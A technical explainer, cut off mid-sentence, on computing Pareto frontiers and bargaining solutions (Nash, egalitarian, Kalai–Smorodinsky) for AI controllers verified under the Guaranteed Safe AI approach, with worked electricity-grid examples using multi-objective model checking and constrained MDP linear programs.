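# Computing Pareto frontiers and bargaining outcomes over verified AI policies

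## What is being computed, and for whom?

When one AI system serves several groups of people, its designers can usually tune it to favour one group at the expense of another. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, offers rules for settling such conflicts. A bargaining rule picks one option as the agreement, based on what each group would get under every option and what each would get if the talks failed. Multi-objective optimisation finds the options worth bargaining over. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a system will behave, which gives the groups reason to rely on the result.

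An electricity grid that spans several regions might have a controller that decides every few minutes which power stations to run, when to charge or drain the batteries and, if supply falls short, which region loses power. Every region wants power, but on a windless January evening there isn't enough for all of them. A controller that always protects the populous south may keep the number of homes without power low while the north bears nearly every cut. This controller has no programming error, but the regions want different controllers and have to agree on one before anyone switches it on.

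Each region here is a *party*, a stakeholder whose interests count in the choice. The parties are choosing a *policy*, the controller's complete rule for picking actions.

### Where bargaining enters a guaranteed safe system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches to AI safety with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. For the grid, it covers how demand, weather and line failures evolve and how each switching decision affects them. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, for instance that the chance of the whole grid collapsing in any year stays below some small number. A *verifier* then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that covers all inputs. Weaker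 ones are a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes correct as computing time grows.

They justify this machinery by arguing that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. They point out that users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation. Their alternative depends entirely on the world model, which they require to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. If the model understates how often ice brings down the northern lines, the north will still lose power even though the proof is valid. A bargain based on the model's predictions has the same weakness, since the north would have negotiated using the wrong numbers.

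Bargaining can come in at two places. The first is setting the limits on risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and write that these should ideally come from collective deliberation, so the parties may have to bargain over them. The second is choosing among the policies that meet the limits, since there is usually more than one. For example, among the grid controllers that keep the risk of collapse low enough, some serve the north better and others the south.

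David Dalrymple (davidad) had earlier proposed software for this second job in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In his draft, AI services help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by reward, searches for policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes. A "bargaining solver" then calculates how much each policy is worth to each party and selects a Pareto-optimal bargaining solution, meaning that no other policy would make one party better off without making another worse off. Any randomness needed for the choice would come from a publicly verifiable source. The parties then receive reports on the proposed policy and on where the world is heading without it, and decide whether to deploy it, perhaps by a weighted majority vote.

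The draft describes the solver in a single sentence and doesn't specify which bargaining solution it should use. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, an explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, raises a more basic difficulty. Someone has to decide who the parties are (countries, religions, companies, people not yet born), who speaks for each, how much weight each carries, and how to evaluate each party's gains and losses in each scenario. These questions are hard, and an algorithm can't answer most of them. A solver can give future generations a weight of one or zero, for example, but it can't determine which is correct. Once people have settled the parties, their weights and their utilities, the remaining problem is mathematical.

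### What became of the proposal

In March 2024 Dalrymple added a note to the draft calling it "largely outdated" and referring readers to his programme thesis for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research. That thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), assigned the bargaining problem to technical area TA1.4, "Sociotechnical integration". Its teams were to design ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, to "suggest quantitative bargaining solutions that could facilitate multi-objective certifiable ML", and to make go/no-go decisions about deployment. His examples of early demonstrations included balancing electricity grids.

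That October, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams, out of £59 million for the whole programme. It invited work that included frameworks for exploring the Pareto frontier with offline multi-objective reinforcement learning (which learns from recorded data) and for finding a policy that implements the bargaining solution in a reasonable number of iterations. ARIA later listed "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach", under Markus Brill, among the TA1.4 projects. Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. It is closely related to bargaining theory, but many of its methods use rankings or votes and don't measure how much each party gains.

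The programme around TA1.4 has since changed a great deal. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning area, whose tasks had included training the policies, because he now expected frontier AI models to acquire many of the necessary abilities soon by default. According to the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which include power grids, and turned to cybersecurity, but let the existing first-phase application projects finish. Nora Ammann became programme director and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role.

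In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, from May 2026, Ammann still wants quantitative bargaining solutions for TA1.4, and now asks for ones that can handle partial or uncertain information about the parties' preferences. As of September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* still had a section for TA1.4, but the funding open to new applicants was for cybersecurity. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. So ARIA still treats the bargaining problem as open and worth funding, but Ammann now hopes to reach energy systems, where someone might have tested a solution on real parties, as the tools mature.

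### The model, the policies and the frontier

The standard world model for this kind of computation is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a finite set of states, a set of available actions in each state and, for every state $s$ and action $a$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$. These probabilities sum to one and depend only on the current state and action. In the grid model, a state might record demand in each region, the charge in each battery and which lines are down.

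Formally, a policy $\sigma$ takes the history of states and actions so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available now. So it may remember and it may randomise. A *memoryless* policy looks only at the current state, and a *pure* one never randomises. Together with a starting state, a policy fixes the probability of every possible course of events, and hence the expected utility $u_i(\sigma)$ of each party $i$. The list of these numbers for all $k$ parties is the policy's *value vector*:

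$$u(\sigma) = (u_1(\sigma), \ldots, u_k(\sigma)).$$

Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, took each utility to be the probability that some property holds. In their example, a server has two clients, and the property for each client is that every request it issues eventually receives a response. Raising that probability for one client may lower it for the other.

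The *achievable set* $U$ contains every vector that the parties could get or better:

$$U = \{\, r : u(\sigma) \ge r \text{ for some policy or lottery } \sigma \,\},$$

where the inequality holds for each party separately, and a *lottery* is a single random draw, made before deployment, that decides which of several policies to use. Letting in vectors that are worse than what some policy delivers does no harm, since nobody would choose them, and it makes the set easier to describe. Lotteries make it convex: if two vectors are achievable, so is every point on the straight line between them. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* when no other makes one party better off without making another worse off, and the *Pareto frontier* is the set of value vectors of all such policies.

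Etessami and colleagues illustrated these ideas with an MDP small enough to solve by eye. The controller picks one of three actions in the starting state, and each party has its own target state. In the grid example, suppose a storm has blacked out two regions, north and south, and reaching a region's target state means its power is back tonight.

| Action | Probability for the north | Probability for the south |
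|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Now plot the north's probability on the horizontal axis and the south's on the vertical. The frontier starts on the horizontal axis at (0.6, 0), climbs steeply and slightly leftward to a corner at (0.5, 0.5), then bends and runs up a much gentler slope to (0, 0.8) on the vertical axis. Along the steep stretch the north gives up 0.1 and the south gains 0.5. Along the gentle one the north gives up 0.5 and the south gains only 0.3. The achievable set is everything on or under this bent line, which is to say all non-negative points that satisfy

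$$5u_1 + u_2 \le 3 \quad\text{and}\quad 3u_1 + 5u_2 \le 4.$$

Some lotteries are below the frontier. For example, a fair coin toss between $a_1$ and $a_2$ yields (0.3, 0.4), and both regions prefer $a_3$ to this lottery.

A safety specification rules out some of these points. Suppose it requires a probability of at least 0.3 for each region. Then $a_1$ and $a_2$ on their own are ruled out, and the frontier shrinks to the part between (0.54, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.62). The first endpoint comes from mixing $a_3$ (60% of the time) with $a_1$, and the second from mixing $a_3$ with $a_2$ in the same proportion. The corner at (0.5, 0.5) remains, along with infinitely many points on either side of it, so efficiency and safety together narrow the choice but don't determine it.

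### Three bargaining solutions

Bargaining theory also requires a *disagreement point* $d = (d_1, \ldots, d_k)$, which lists what each party gets if they reach no agreement. For a real grid, this might be the service each region has under the existing controller. In the storm example, suppose neither region gets its power back tonight without a deal, so $d = (0, 0)$. Party $i$'s *gain* is $u_i - d_i$.

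The *Nash solution*, after the mathematician John Nash, is the achievable outcome with the largest product of gains:

$$\max_{u \in U,\; u \ge d} \ \prod_{i=1}^{k} (u_i - d_i).$$

If any party gains nothing the product is zero, so the formula never abandons anyone as long as some outcome gives everyone a gain. The *egalitarian solution* is the achievable outcome with the largest smallest gain:

$$\max_{u \in U} \ \min_{i} \ (u_i - d_i).$$

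For the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* one first works out the most that each party could get while no other party falls below its disagreement value, $m_i = \max\{u_i : u \in U,\ u \ge d\}$. The solution is the best outcome that gives every party the same fraction $t$ of its largest possible gain:

$$\max \ t \quad \text{such that} \quad d + t\,(m - d) \in U.$$

In the storm example, the Nash and egalitarian solutions are both (0.5, 0.5). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.41, 0.55), which favors the south more because the south's best case is better.

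The formulas also differ in what they assume about the utilities. If the north's utility is rescaled so that all its numbers grow tenfold, every product of gains also grows tenfold, so the Nash solution selects the same policy. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not change either, because it uses each party's gain as a fraction of its largest possible gain. The egalitarian solution does change, because it compares the parties' gains directly, so they can use it only if they have agreed on a common scale. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is sensitive to which policies the specification rules out. Requiring at least 0.3 for each region leaves (0.41, 0.55) available but lowers both regions' best cases, which moves the solution from that point to about (0.46, 0.53). The Nash solution does not move. The egalitarian formula and, with three or more parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula can stop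 at a point where one party could still gain without making anyone else worse off, and a further round of optimisation is then needed to find that improvement.

The most contentious input is probably the disagreement point $d$. Suppose the regions already have an arrangement that would give them (0.2, 0.4) tonight. The Nash solution then shifts from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.43, 0.54), in favour of the south, which has less to lose if the talks break down. Each region therefore has a motive to argue for a disagreement point that overstates its own fallback, and none of the three formulas can be used to decide which point is right.

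### Mapping, choosing and proving

Three computations start from these definitions, and they are easy to confuse. *Mapping the frontier* means describing all the efficient outcomes, exactly or approximately. In the storm example, these are three corner points and the two edges that join them. Parties want the map when they have not yet settled on a bargaining rule, or when they want to see how much they would lose by making a concession before they make it.

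*Computing one outcome* takes the rule and the disagreement point as given and returns a single value vector, along with a policy or lottery that attains it. An algorithm for this may never visit most of the frontier.

*Proving the result* matters because the parties may not trust whoever ran the computation, who might, for example, work for the south. The proof must show that the chosen policy meets every party's constraints and that no alternative scores higher under the agreed rule. The first claim concerns only the chosen policy, but the second concerns every possible policy. Sometimes a short argument covers them all. In the storm example, the two probabilities for each action add up to 0.6, 0.8 and 1. No lottery over the three actions can have a total above 1, so nothing can improve on (0.5, 0.5) for one region without making the other worse off. Anyone can check this with three additions,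 regardless of how the answer was found. Checking policies one at a time is impractical for larger models. With a hundred states and three actions in each, there are $3^{100}$ policies, about $5 \times 10^{47}$, even counting only those that neither remember nor randomise.

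## How does a model checker find every trade-off a world model allows?

A model checker is a program that takes a mathematical model of a system and a precisely stated property, and computes whether the property holds or how probable it is. It does this without going through the policies one at a time. Engineers mostly use model checkers to confirm that a property holds whatever the controller does. Parties who still have to choose a controller can instead use one to find out whether any policy would give all of them what they want. PRISM and Storm are model checkers for systems that involve chance.

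### Turning requests into target states

In the storm example, each region wanted only power tonight, and a single target state recorded whether the region got it. Real requests often concern the whole course of events. For example, the north might ask that every outage there eventually ends. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) is a formal language for such requests. It adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to statements about the current state, so the north's request becomes "always, if the north has lost power, then eventually it has power".

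The checker translates each formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads events one by one. The automaton for the north's request has two states, "no outage open" and "outage open". Losing power moves it into the second state, and getting power back returns it to the first. The request holds exactly when the automaton is in "no outage open" infinitely often. Other formulas need a more general acceptance rule. A *deterministic Rabin automaton* has a list of pairs of sets of states, and a sequence of events satisfies the formula if, for at least one pair, the automaton visits one set infinitely often and the other only finitely often.

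Next the checker multiplies the automata with the MDP. Each state of the product records the state of the grid and the state of every party's automaton. The probabilities don't change, because the automata only record what happens. The product can be much larger than the grid model. If twenty parties each have a two-state automaton, it can have $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as many states.

The requests still refer to what happens for ever, so the checker has to reduce them to targets that a run can reach in finite time. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) explains how. The checker looks for *end components*, which are groups of states and actions where the controller can stay for ever and can get from any state to any other. Under any policy, a run almost surely settles in one of them. For each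 end component that isn't part of a larger one, and for each subset of the parties, the checker tests whether the controller could satisfy every party in the subset by staying inside. If it could, the checker adds an action that leads from the component to a new target state labelled with those parties.

In a small example from Baier and colleagues, one end component consists of two states. One property requires infinitely many visits to the first state, and another allows only finitely many. Once inside the component, the controller can satisfy either property with certainty, but it can't satisfy both. So the component gets an exit to a target for each property, but none to a target for the pair. After this step, the probability of satisfying a party's request equals the probability of reaching a target that carries its label, and every problem has the same form as the storm example, with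 more states.

### Testing one set of demands

Suppose the parties now propose a vector $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_k)$ of minimum probabilities and want to know whether any policy delivers it. Etessami and colleagues answer this with a *linear program*, a problem with linear constraints that standard algorithms solve in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. Its unknowns are numbers $y_{s,a}$, the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ before the run reaches a target. Together they make up the policy's *occupancy measure*. They have to balance, since a run leaves each non-target state as often as it enters it:

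$$\sum_a y_{s,a} = \alpha_s + \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\, y_{s',a'},$$

where $\alpha_s$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. Party $i$'s demand adds one more constraint. If $F_i$ is the set of targets that count for party $i$, then

$$\sum_{s,a} p(F_i \mid s,a)\, y_{s,a} \ge r_i .$$

If non-negative numbers satisfy all of these constraints, the vector is achievable, and a suitable policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $y_{s,a} / \sum_{a'} y_{s,a'}$. If no such numbers exist, no policy achieves the vector. (The checker first removes states from which no target is reachable, because a run could circle there for ever and make the expected counts infinite.)

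The storm example has one non-target state, so the balance condition reduces to $y_1 + y_2 + y_3 = 1$. If the north asks for 0.4 and the south for 0.55, the demands are

$$0.6\,y_1 + 0.5\,y_3 \ge 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,y_2 + 0.5\,y_3 \ge 0.55.$$

Taking $a_3$ with probability 0.8 and $a_2$ with probability 0.2 meets both, and gives the regions 0.4 and 0.56. The larger model has a hundred states with three actions in each, so its program has only 300 unknowns, despite the vast number of policies.

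The linear program only produces memoryless policies, but Etessami and colleagues prove that policies with memory can't achieve any vector that memoryless ones can't match. Suppose one could. The vectors that memoryless policies achieve form a convex set, so some choice of non-negative weights, one per party, would give the new vector a higher weighted sum than any vector in that set. But some memoryless policy always maximizes a single weighted sum of reachability probabilities, which is a contradiction. The proof applies to reaching targets in the product. A policy that is memoryless there may still need memory in the original grid, because the product's states include the states of the automata.

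The checker can also handle conditions joined by "or", such as "the north gets at least 0.4 or the south gets at least 0.6". It splits the condition into separate cases and tests each, though the number of cases can grow exponentially with the length of the condition. When the parties care only whether something is certain or possible at all, the checker can search the graph of states instead of solving a linear program.

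For fixed requests, the running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP. In the worst case, it is doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Etessami and colleagues note that the bound is the same for a single LTL formula, so having several parties does not worsen it. More parties can still make the problem harder, however. Baier and colleagues prove that deciding whether one end component can satisfy a whole list of Rabin properties is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time when the list can be arbitrarily long. The method is therefore best suited to short requests from a few parties on a large model, which is what Etessami and colleagues expect in most applications.

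### How many corners a frontier can have

Testing one proposal is much easier than listing every efficient outcome. Three corners were enough to describe the frontier in the storm example, but in Theorem 2.1, Etessami and colleagues construct a family of MDPs with $n$ states and only two parties whose frontiers have $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners. This means at least $n^{c \log n}$ corners for some positive constant $c$ once $n$ is large. This bound grows faster than any fixed power of $n$, though more slowly than $2^n$. The theorem does not specify $c$, so we can't use it to calculate the number of corners for, say, a thousand states.

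The proof starts with a road network from earlier research, which a traveller crosses layer by layer and in which each road has two costs, such as time and money. In the worst of these networks, the number of routes that minimize some weighting of the two costs grows as fast as the theorem requires. Etessami and colleagues turn each road into an action. After each action, the run continues to the next layer with probability 1/2, and it has a small chance of ending in the first party's target or the second's. A road that takes less time gives the first party a better chance, and one that costs less money does the same for the second. These chances double from each layer to the next, which cancels the halving. A party's total probability of reaching its target along a route is then a constant minus a fixed multiple of the route's cost to that party, so the corners of the two problems match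 one for one.

No program can list all these corners in polynomial time, because just writing them down would take too long. But for any percentage tolerance, Etessami and colleagues can compute in polynomial time a set of achievable vectors that comes within that tolerance of everything achievable.

### Closing in from both sides

Etessami and colleagues did not implement their algorithms. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012), in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking*, developed a faster method and built it into PRISM. It answers three kinds of question:

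- An *achievability query* asks whether some policy meets every party's minimum. It tests a deal that is already on the table, such as 0.4 for the north and 0.55 for the south.
- A *numerical query* asks how much one party can get while the others keep their minimums. If the south insists on 0.6, the most the north can have is one third, so the query puts a price on the south's demand.
- A *Pareto query* asks for the whole frontier, or an approximation to it.

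The method answers all of them with *weighted solves*. A weighted solve multiplies each party's utility by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and finds a policy that maximises the total. This is an ordinary optimisation with a single objective. The policy's value vector $q$ is a point on the edge of the achievable set. Because no policy has a higher weighted total, every achievable vector $u$ satisfies $w \cdot u \le w \cdot q$. With two parties, this means that nothing beyond the straight line $w \cdot u = w \cdot q$, which passes through $q$, is achievable.

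After several solves, the points found and those reachable by drawing lots between them form an inner region in which every point is achievable. The lines bound an outer region that contains all achievable points, so the frontier lies in the gap between the two regions. The method finds a place where the gap is wide, chooses the next weights to match the direction of the inner region's edge there, and solves again. It stops once the widest gap is below a tolerance that the user sets.

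In the storm example, the method first considers only the north, with weights (1, 0), and then only the south, with weights (0, 1). This gives the two ends of the frontier, (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8). The bounding lines $u_1 = 0.6$ and $u_2 = 0.8$ meet at (0.6, 0.8), so at this stage that outcome could still be achievable. It is 0.48 away from the nearest point of the inner region. The straight edge between the two known points has the equation $4u_1 + 3u_2 = 2.4$, so the next weights are (4, 3).

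| Weights (north, south) | Best action | Value vector | Bound on all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | $a_1$ | (0.6, 0) | $u_1 \le 0.6$ |
| (0, 1) | $a_2$ | (0, 0.8) | $u_2 \le 0.8$ |
| (4, 3) | $a_3$ | (0.5, 0.5) | $4u_1 + 3u_2 \le 3.5$ |
| (3, 5) | $a_2$ and $a_3$ tie | no new corner | $3u_1 + 5u_2 \le 4$ |
| (5, 1) | $a_1$ and $a_3$ tie | no new corner | $5u_1 + u_2 \le 3$ |

The third solve finds the corner at (0.5, 0.5) and reduces the widest gap to about 0.14. The outer region still sticks out at two points, (0.275, 0.8) and about (0.6, 0.37). The last two solves test the edges beneath these points. Each ends in a tie between two known corners, which proves that the edge between them is part of the frontier. The gap is now zero, and the last two bounds are the two inequalities that define the achievable set.

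With two parties, an exact answer takes roughly twice as many solves as there are corners, one to find each corner and one to confirm each edge. Etessami and colleagues' worst-case models would need far too many solves, which is why the tolerance matters.

Choosing weights this way is also better than trying them at regular intervals. Suppose a designer runs eleven solves, raising the north's share of the total weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Four solves return $a_2$, five return $a_3$ and two return $a_1$. The designer has done more than twice the work to find the same three corners, and still hasn't shown that the edges between them are exact.

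An achievability query can stop much earlier. Suppose the regions propose (0.45, 0.55). Equal weights lead to (0.5, 0.5), which doesn't give the south enough, and weights (0, 1) lead to (0, 0.8). No lottery between the two reaches the proposal, so the method tries the weights (3, 5) of the edge between them. Under these weights the proposal scores 4.1 and the best policy scores only 4, which is enough to verify that the proposal is not achievable. When a proposal is achievable, the method returns a lottery over the policies it has found.

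The speed comes from how the program performs each weighted solve. Forejt and colleagues use *value iteration*, which gives every state $s$ a provisional value $x_s$, starting from zero, and repeatedly replaces it using the best available action:

$$x_s \leftarrow \max_a \Big( \sum_i w_i\, \rho_i(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, x_{s'} \Big).$$

Here $\rho_i(s,a)$ is party $i$'s immediate reward, and a party that wants to reach a target gets a single reward of 1 on first arriving there. The model checker then calculates each party's value under the resulting policy. This takes much less memory than solving a large linear program. It also handles deadlines easily, such as restoring power within twelve hours, because the model checker runs the update for twelve steps. A linear program would need a separate copy of the model for each hour.

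Value iteration loses some exactness when there is no deadline. It stops once the values change by less than a small threshold, but a small change does not prove that the values are close to the true ones. In the storm example, the values build up from zero, so stopping too early makes the maximum look slightly too low. The bounding line would then also be too low and might cut off achievable outcomes. Forejt and colleagues found that smaller thresholds gave very similar results in their experiments. That is reassuring for engineering, but it is not the proof the parties would need if they want a guarantee.

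### What the programs can handle

The 2012 experiments ran on a desktop computer with 8 gigabytes of memory and compared the method with an earlier implementation based on linear programming. On a model of a consensus protocol with 61,017 states, a numerical query took 144 seconds with linear programming and under one second with value iteration. Forejt and colleagues report that the new method was up to about 150 times as fast and could handle models about 20 times as large. The largest model they tested was a task scheduler with nearly 2.5 million states, and the objectives were to finish early and use little energy. Computing its frontier took ten weighted solves and almost ninety minutes.

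The frontiers in these experiments were far from the worst case. With two objectives, the program never needed more than eleven solves. However, for a protocol with about 908,000 states in which agents form teams to carry out tasks, adding a third objective raised the number of solves from 6 to 57 and the time from 13 seconds to 142. No benchmark had more than three objectives, so the results reveal little about how the method would perform with ten parties. A numerical query on the three-objective version needed only two solves and took under ten seconds, which suggests that a group that can agree on its minimums should query those instead of computing the full frontier.

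Forejt and colleagues' implementation in PRISM supports Pareto queries with two or three objectives and accepts temporal-logic properties as well as rewards and deadlines. Baier and colleagues have built a tool on top of Storm that handles several temporal-logic properties at once. It uses either linear programming or an adapted version of the 2012 algorithm, and they note that the adapted algorithm has been faster in practice. Because model checkers have turned out to contain bugs, the tool also issues certificates, which are data that let a separate program check the answer.

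### When the model gives only ranges

All of these computations assume that the world model's probabilities are exact, but nobody knows to three decimal places how likely ice is to bring down a northern line. One cautious alternative is to give each probability a range, which turns the model into an *interval MDP*. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues, 2017) extends the weighted-solve method to these models. A longer version, *Interval Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives*, explains that sensor noise and statistical estimation make exact values impossible to obtain.

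They treat the uncertainty as an imaginary opponent called "nature". Each time the controller picks an action, nature picks the actual probabilities from the ranges. A policy achieves a vector only if every party gets its minimum whatever nature does. In the storm example, suppose $a_3$ restores power to exactly one region, and the chance that it is the north is between 0.4 and 0.6. The action then guarantees each region only 0.4, because nature can pick 0.4 for the north, or pick 0.6 and leave 0.4 for the south. The corner of the frontier moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.4).

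Each weighted solve changes in one place. Where ordinary value iteration averages over the next states, the robust version first has nature shift as much probability as the ranges allow towards the states with the lowest values:

$$x_s \leftarrow \max_a \Big( \sum_i w_i\, \rho_i(s,a) + \min_{h} \sum_{s'} h(s')\, x_{s'} \Big),$$

where $h$ runs over all the probability distributions that fit the ranges. Hahn and colleagues show that a solve still takes time polynomial in the size of the model. An older approach converts the interval MDP into a game between the controller and nature, with a separate move for each extreme choice of probabilities, and the number of such moves can be exponential. Working directly with the ranges avoids this.

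The whole problem is harder. Hahn and colleagues prove that finding a policy that meets all the requests is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most computer scientists believe that some of those problems need more than polynomial time. Hahn and colleagues' own algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. The ranges may not be the only cause of this difficulty, because the theorem allows any number of requests and deadlines, and Forejt and colleagues' method can also need exponentially many solves on ordinary MDPs.

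In practice, Hahn and colleagues' examples were small, and every experiment took a few seconds on a laptop. In one, a robot had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or travelling too far. They divided its surroundings into a grid, which gave a model with 204 states and four actions in each. The model used ranges because the robot's movements depend on its exact position within a square, which the model does not record. They computed the frontier and picked three points on it. For a success probability above 0.95 and an expected distance below 50, the robot took a long route through open space. When they lowered the distance limit to 25 and accepted a success probability of 0.66, it went through a narrow gap. For a compromise between the two, it chose at random between a safe route and a risky one. They simulated each policy 500 times, and the results agreed with the bounds.

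Hahn and colleagues also state that their algorithm always gives the right answer, but they assume that the worst case of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of each party's worst case. This is true when the probabilities are exact, but it can fail when one uncertain event helps one party and hurts another. With equal weights, $a_3$ has an average value of 0.5 whatever the true probabilities are, because one region's loss is always the other's gain. Yet it guarantees each region only 0.4. A weighted solve would rank it above an action that gave both regions exactly 0.45, which is a better guarantee for both. Users of the method should at least recompute each party's worst case separately for the policy it selects. This would expose an overstated guarantee, but it would not find a better policy that the weighted solves had missed.

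## How is one policy optimised for many parties at once?

Parties who have already agreed on a bargaining rule need only one outcome, not the whole Pareto frontier. Perny and Weng observe in *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* that most research on MDPs with several objectives has nevertheless tried to find every Pareto-optimal solution. A more direct approach is to use the bargaining rule as the objective of a single optimisation. The occupancy measure makes this possible by replacing a search through policies with a search through lists of numbers.

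The storm example has only one decision, so it needs a sequel. Suppose the damage will take a while to repair. The power station can supply the south directly, but the north now depends on a battery. Each evening the battery is either charged or flat, and the controller has two options in each case:

| Battery | Action | North has power | South has power | Battery next evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
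| charged | release | 1 | 1 | flat |
| charged | hold | 0 | 1 | charged |
| flat | supply | 0 | 1 | flat |
| flat | recharge | 0 | 0 | charged |

Recharging takes the station's whole output, so both regions have no power that evening. The north wants the controller to recharge whenever the battery is flat, and the south would rather it never did. The battery starts charged.

### Expected visits with a discount

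This grid has no target state that ends the run, so the expected number of visits to some states is infinite. The usual remedy is a *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number below 1. Utility that arrives $t$ evenings from now counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much as utility tonight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the totals are the same as if the repair crews had a 10% chance of finishing after each evening. The discounted occupancy measure is

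$$y_{s,a} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

Its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here is ten evenings. (Some authors multiply everything by $1-\gamma$ so that the entries add up to one.) The balance condition from the previous section gains a factor of $\gamma$:

$$\sum_a y_{s,a} = \alpha_s + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\, y_{s',a'}.$$

For the battery, this gives one equation for each state:

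$$y_{\text{release}} + y_{\text{hold}} = 1 + 0.9\,(y_{\text{hold}} + y_{\text{recharge}}),$$
$$y_{\text{supply}} + y_{\text{recharge}} = 0.9\,(y_{\text{release}} + y_{\text{supply}}).$$

Each visit to a state and action gives party $i$ a fixed utility $\rho_i(s,a)$, so its value is a weighted sum of the visits:

$$u_i = \sum_{s,a} \rho_i(s,a)\, y_{s,a}.$$

Each party's value is linear in $y$. In the example, the north's value is $y_{\text{release}}$. The south has power every evening except when the battery is recharging, so its value is $10 - y_{\text{recharge}}$.

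The controller takes each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the visits to the current state, using the same formula as before. If the policy never visits a state, *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) allows any choice there. That is harmless if the world model is right. If it might be wrong, the designers should set a safe default for those states, because the real grid could reach one.

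Policies with memory can't do better than memoryless ones. Any policy's occupancy measure satisfies the balance equations, so the formula turns it into a memoryless policy. Once the action probabilities in every state are fixed, the balance equations have only one solution, so the memoryless policy has the same expected visits as the original and gives every party the same value. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger (2006), in *Markov decision processes with multiple objectives*, proved that memoryless policies reach every Pareto-optimal point in discounted models. The argument also covers lotteries, because a lottery's occupancy measure is the average of its policies' occupancy measures. Memory can help with goals that depend on how evenly each individual run turns out, which the argument doesn't cover.

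### One party's best outcome under the others' guarantees

Suppose party 1 should get as much as possible while each other party $i$ keeps a guaranteed minimum $\tau_i$. An MDP with guarantees like these is a *constrained MDP*. The standard linear program for it, which *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) credits to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, is

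$$\max_{y \ge 0} \ \sum_{s,a} \rho_1(s,a)\, y_{s,a} \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_{s,a} \rho_i(s,a)\, y_{s,a} \ge \tau_i \ \text{ for } i = 2, \ldots, k,$$

together with the balance equations. This answers the numerical query of the previous section in one optimisation.

Suppose the south insists on a value of at least 7. The controller can then recharge for at most 3 discounted evenings, and the north gets 3.7. The solution has $y_{\text{release}} = 3.7$, $y_{\text{hold}} = 0$, $y_{\text{supply}} = 3.3$ and $y_{\text{recharge}} = 3$. When the battery is charged, the controller always releases it. When it is flat, the controller recharges with probability $3/6.3$, or about 48%.

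With $n$ states and $m$ actions in each, the program has $nm$ unknowns, $n$ balance equations and $k-1$ guarantees. If five parties shared the earlier model with a hundred states, the program would have 104 constraints, not counting the requirement that no unknown is negative. Each extra party adds only one constraint. *Linear programming formulation*, a chapter of lecture notes updated in March 2026, lists this ease of adding constraints as one advantage of linear programming over other ways of solving MDPs.

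The same count limits the number of states in which the controller has to randomise. A linear program that has a solution has one at a corner of the feasible region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of constraints, $n + k - 1$. Each state that the policy visits needs at least one positive unknown, which leaves at most $k-1$ extra. So the policy needs to randomise in at most $k-1$ states, one for each guarantee. The battery example has one guarantee and one such state. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) extends the bound to models with infinitely many states. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) gives a similar bound for long-run averages.

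Some parties may dislike a controller that chooses at random, but without randomness, a memoryless policy must either always recharge a flat battery or never recharge it. Always recharging gives each region about 5.26, which breaks the south's guarantee. Never recharging gives the south 10 but cuts the north from 3.7 to 1. Ruling out randomness also makes the computation harder. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues show in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* that with deterministic memoryless policies, deciding whether a set of demands is achievable is NP-complete even for two parties.

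### What a guarantee costs

Every linear program has a companion, its *dual*, whose solutions put bounds on the original. For the constrained MDP, Tercan and Ozay write the dual in a form equivalent to

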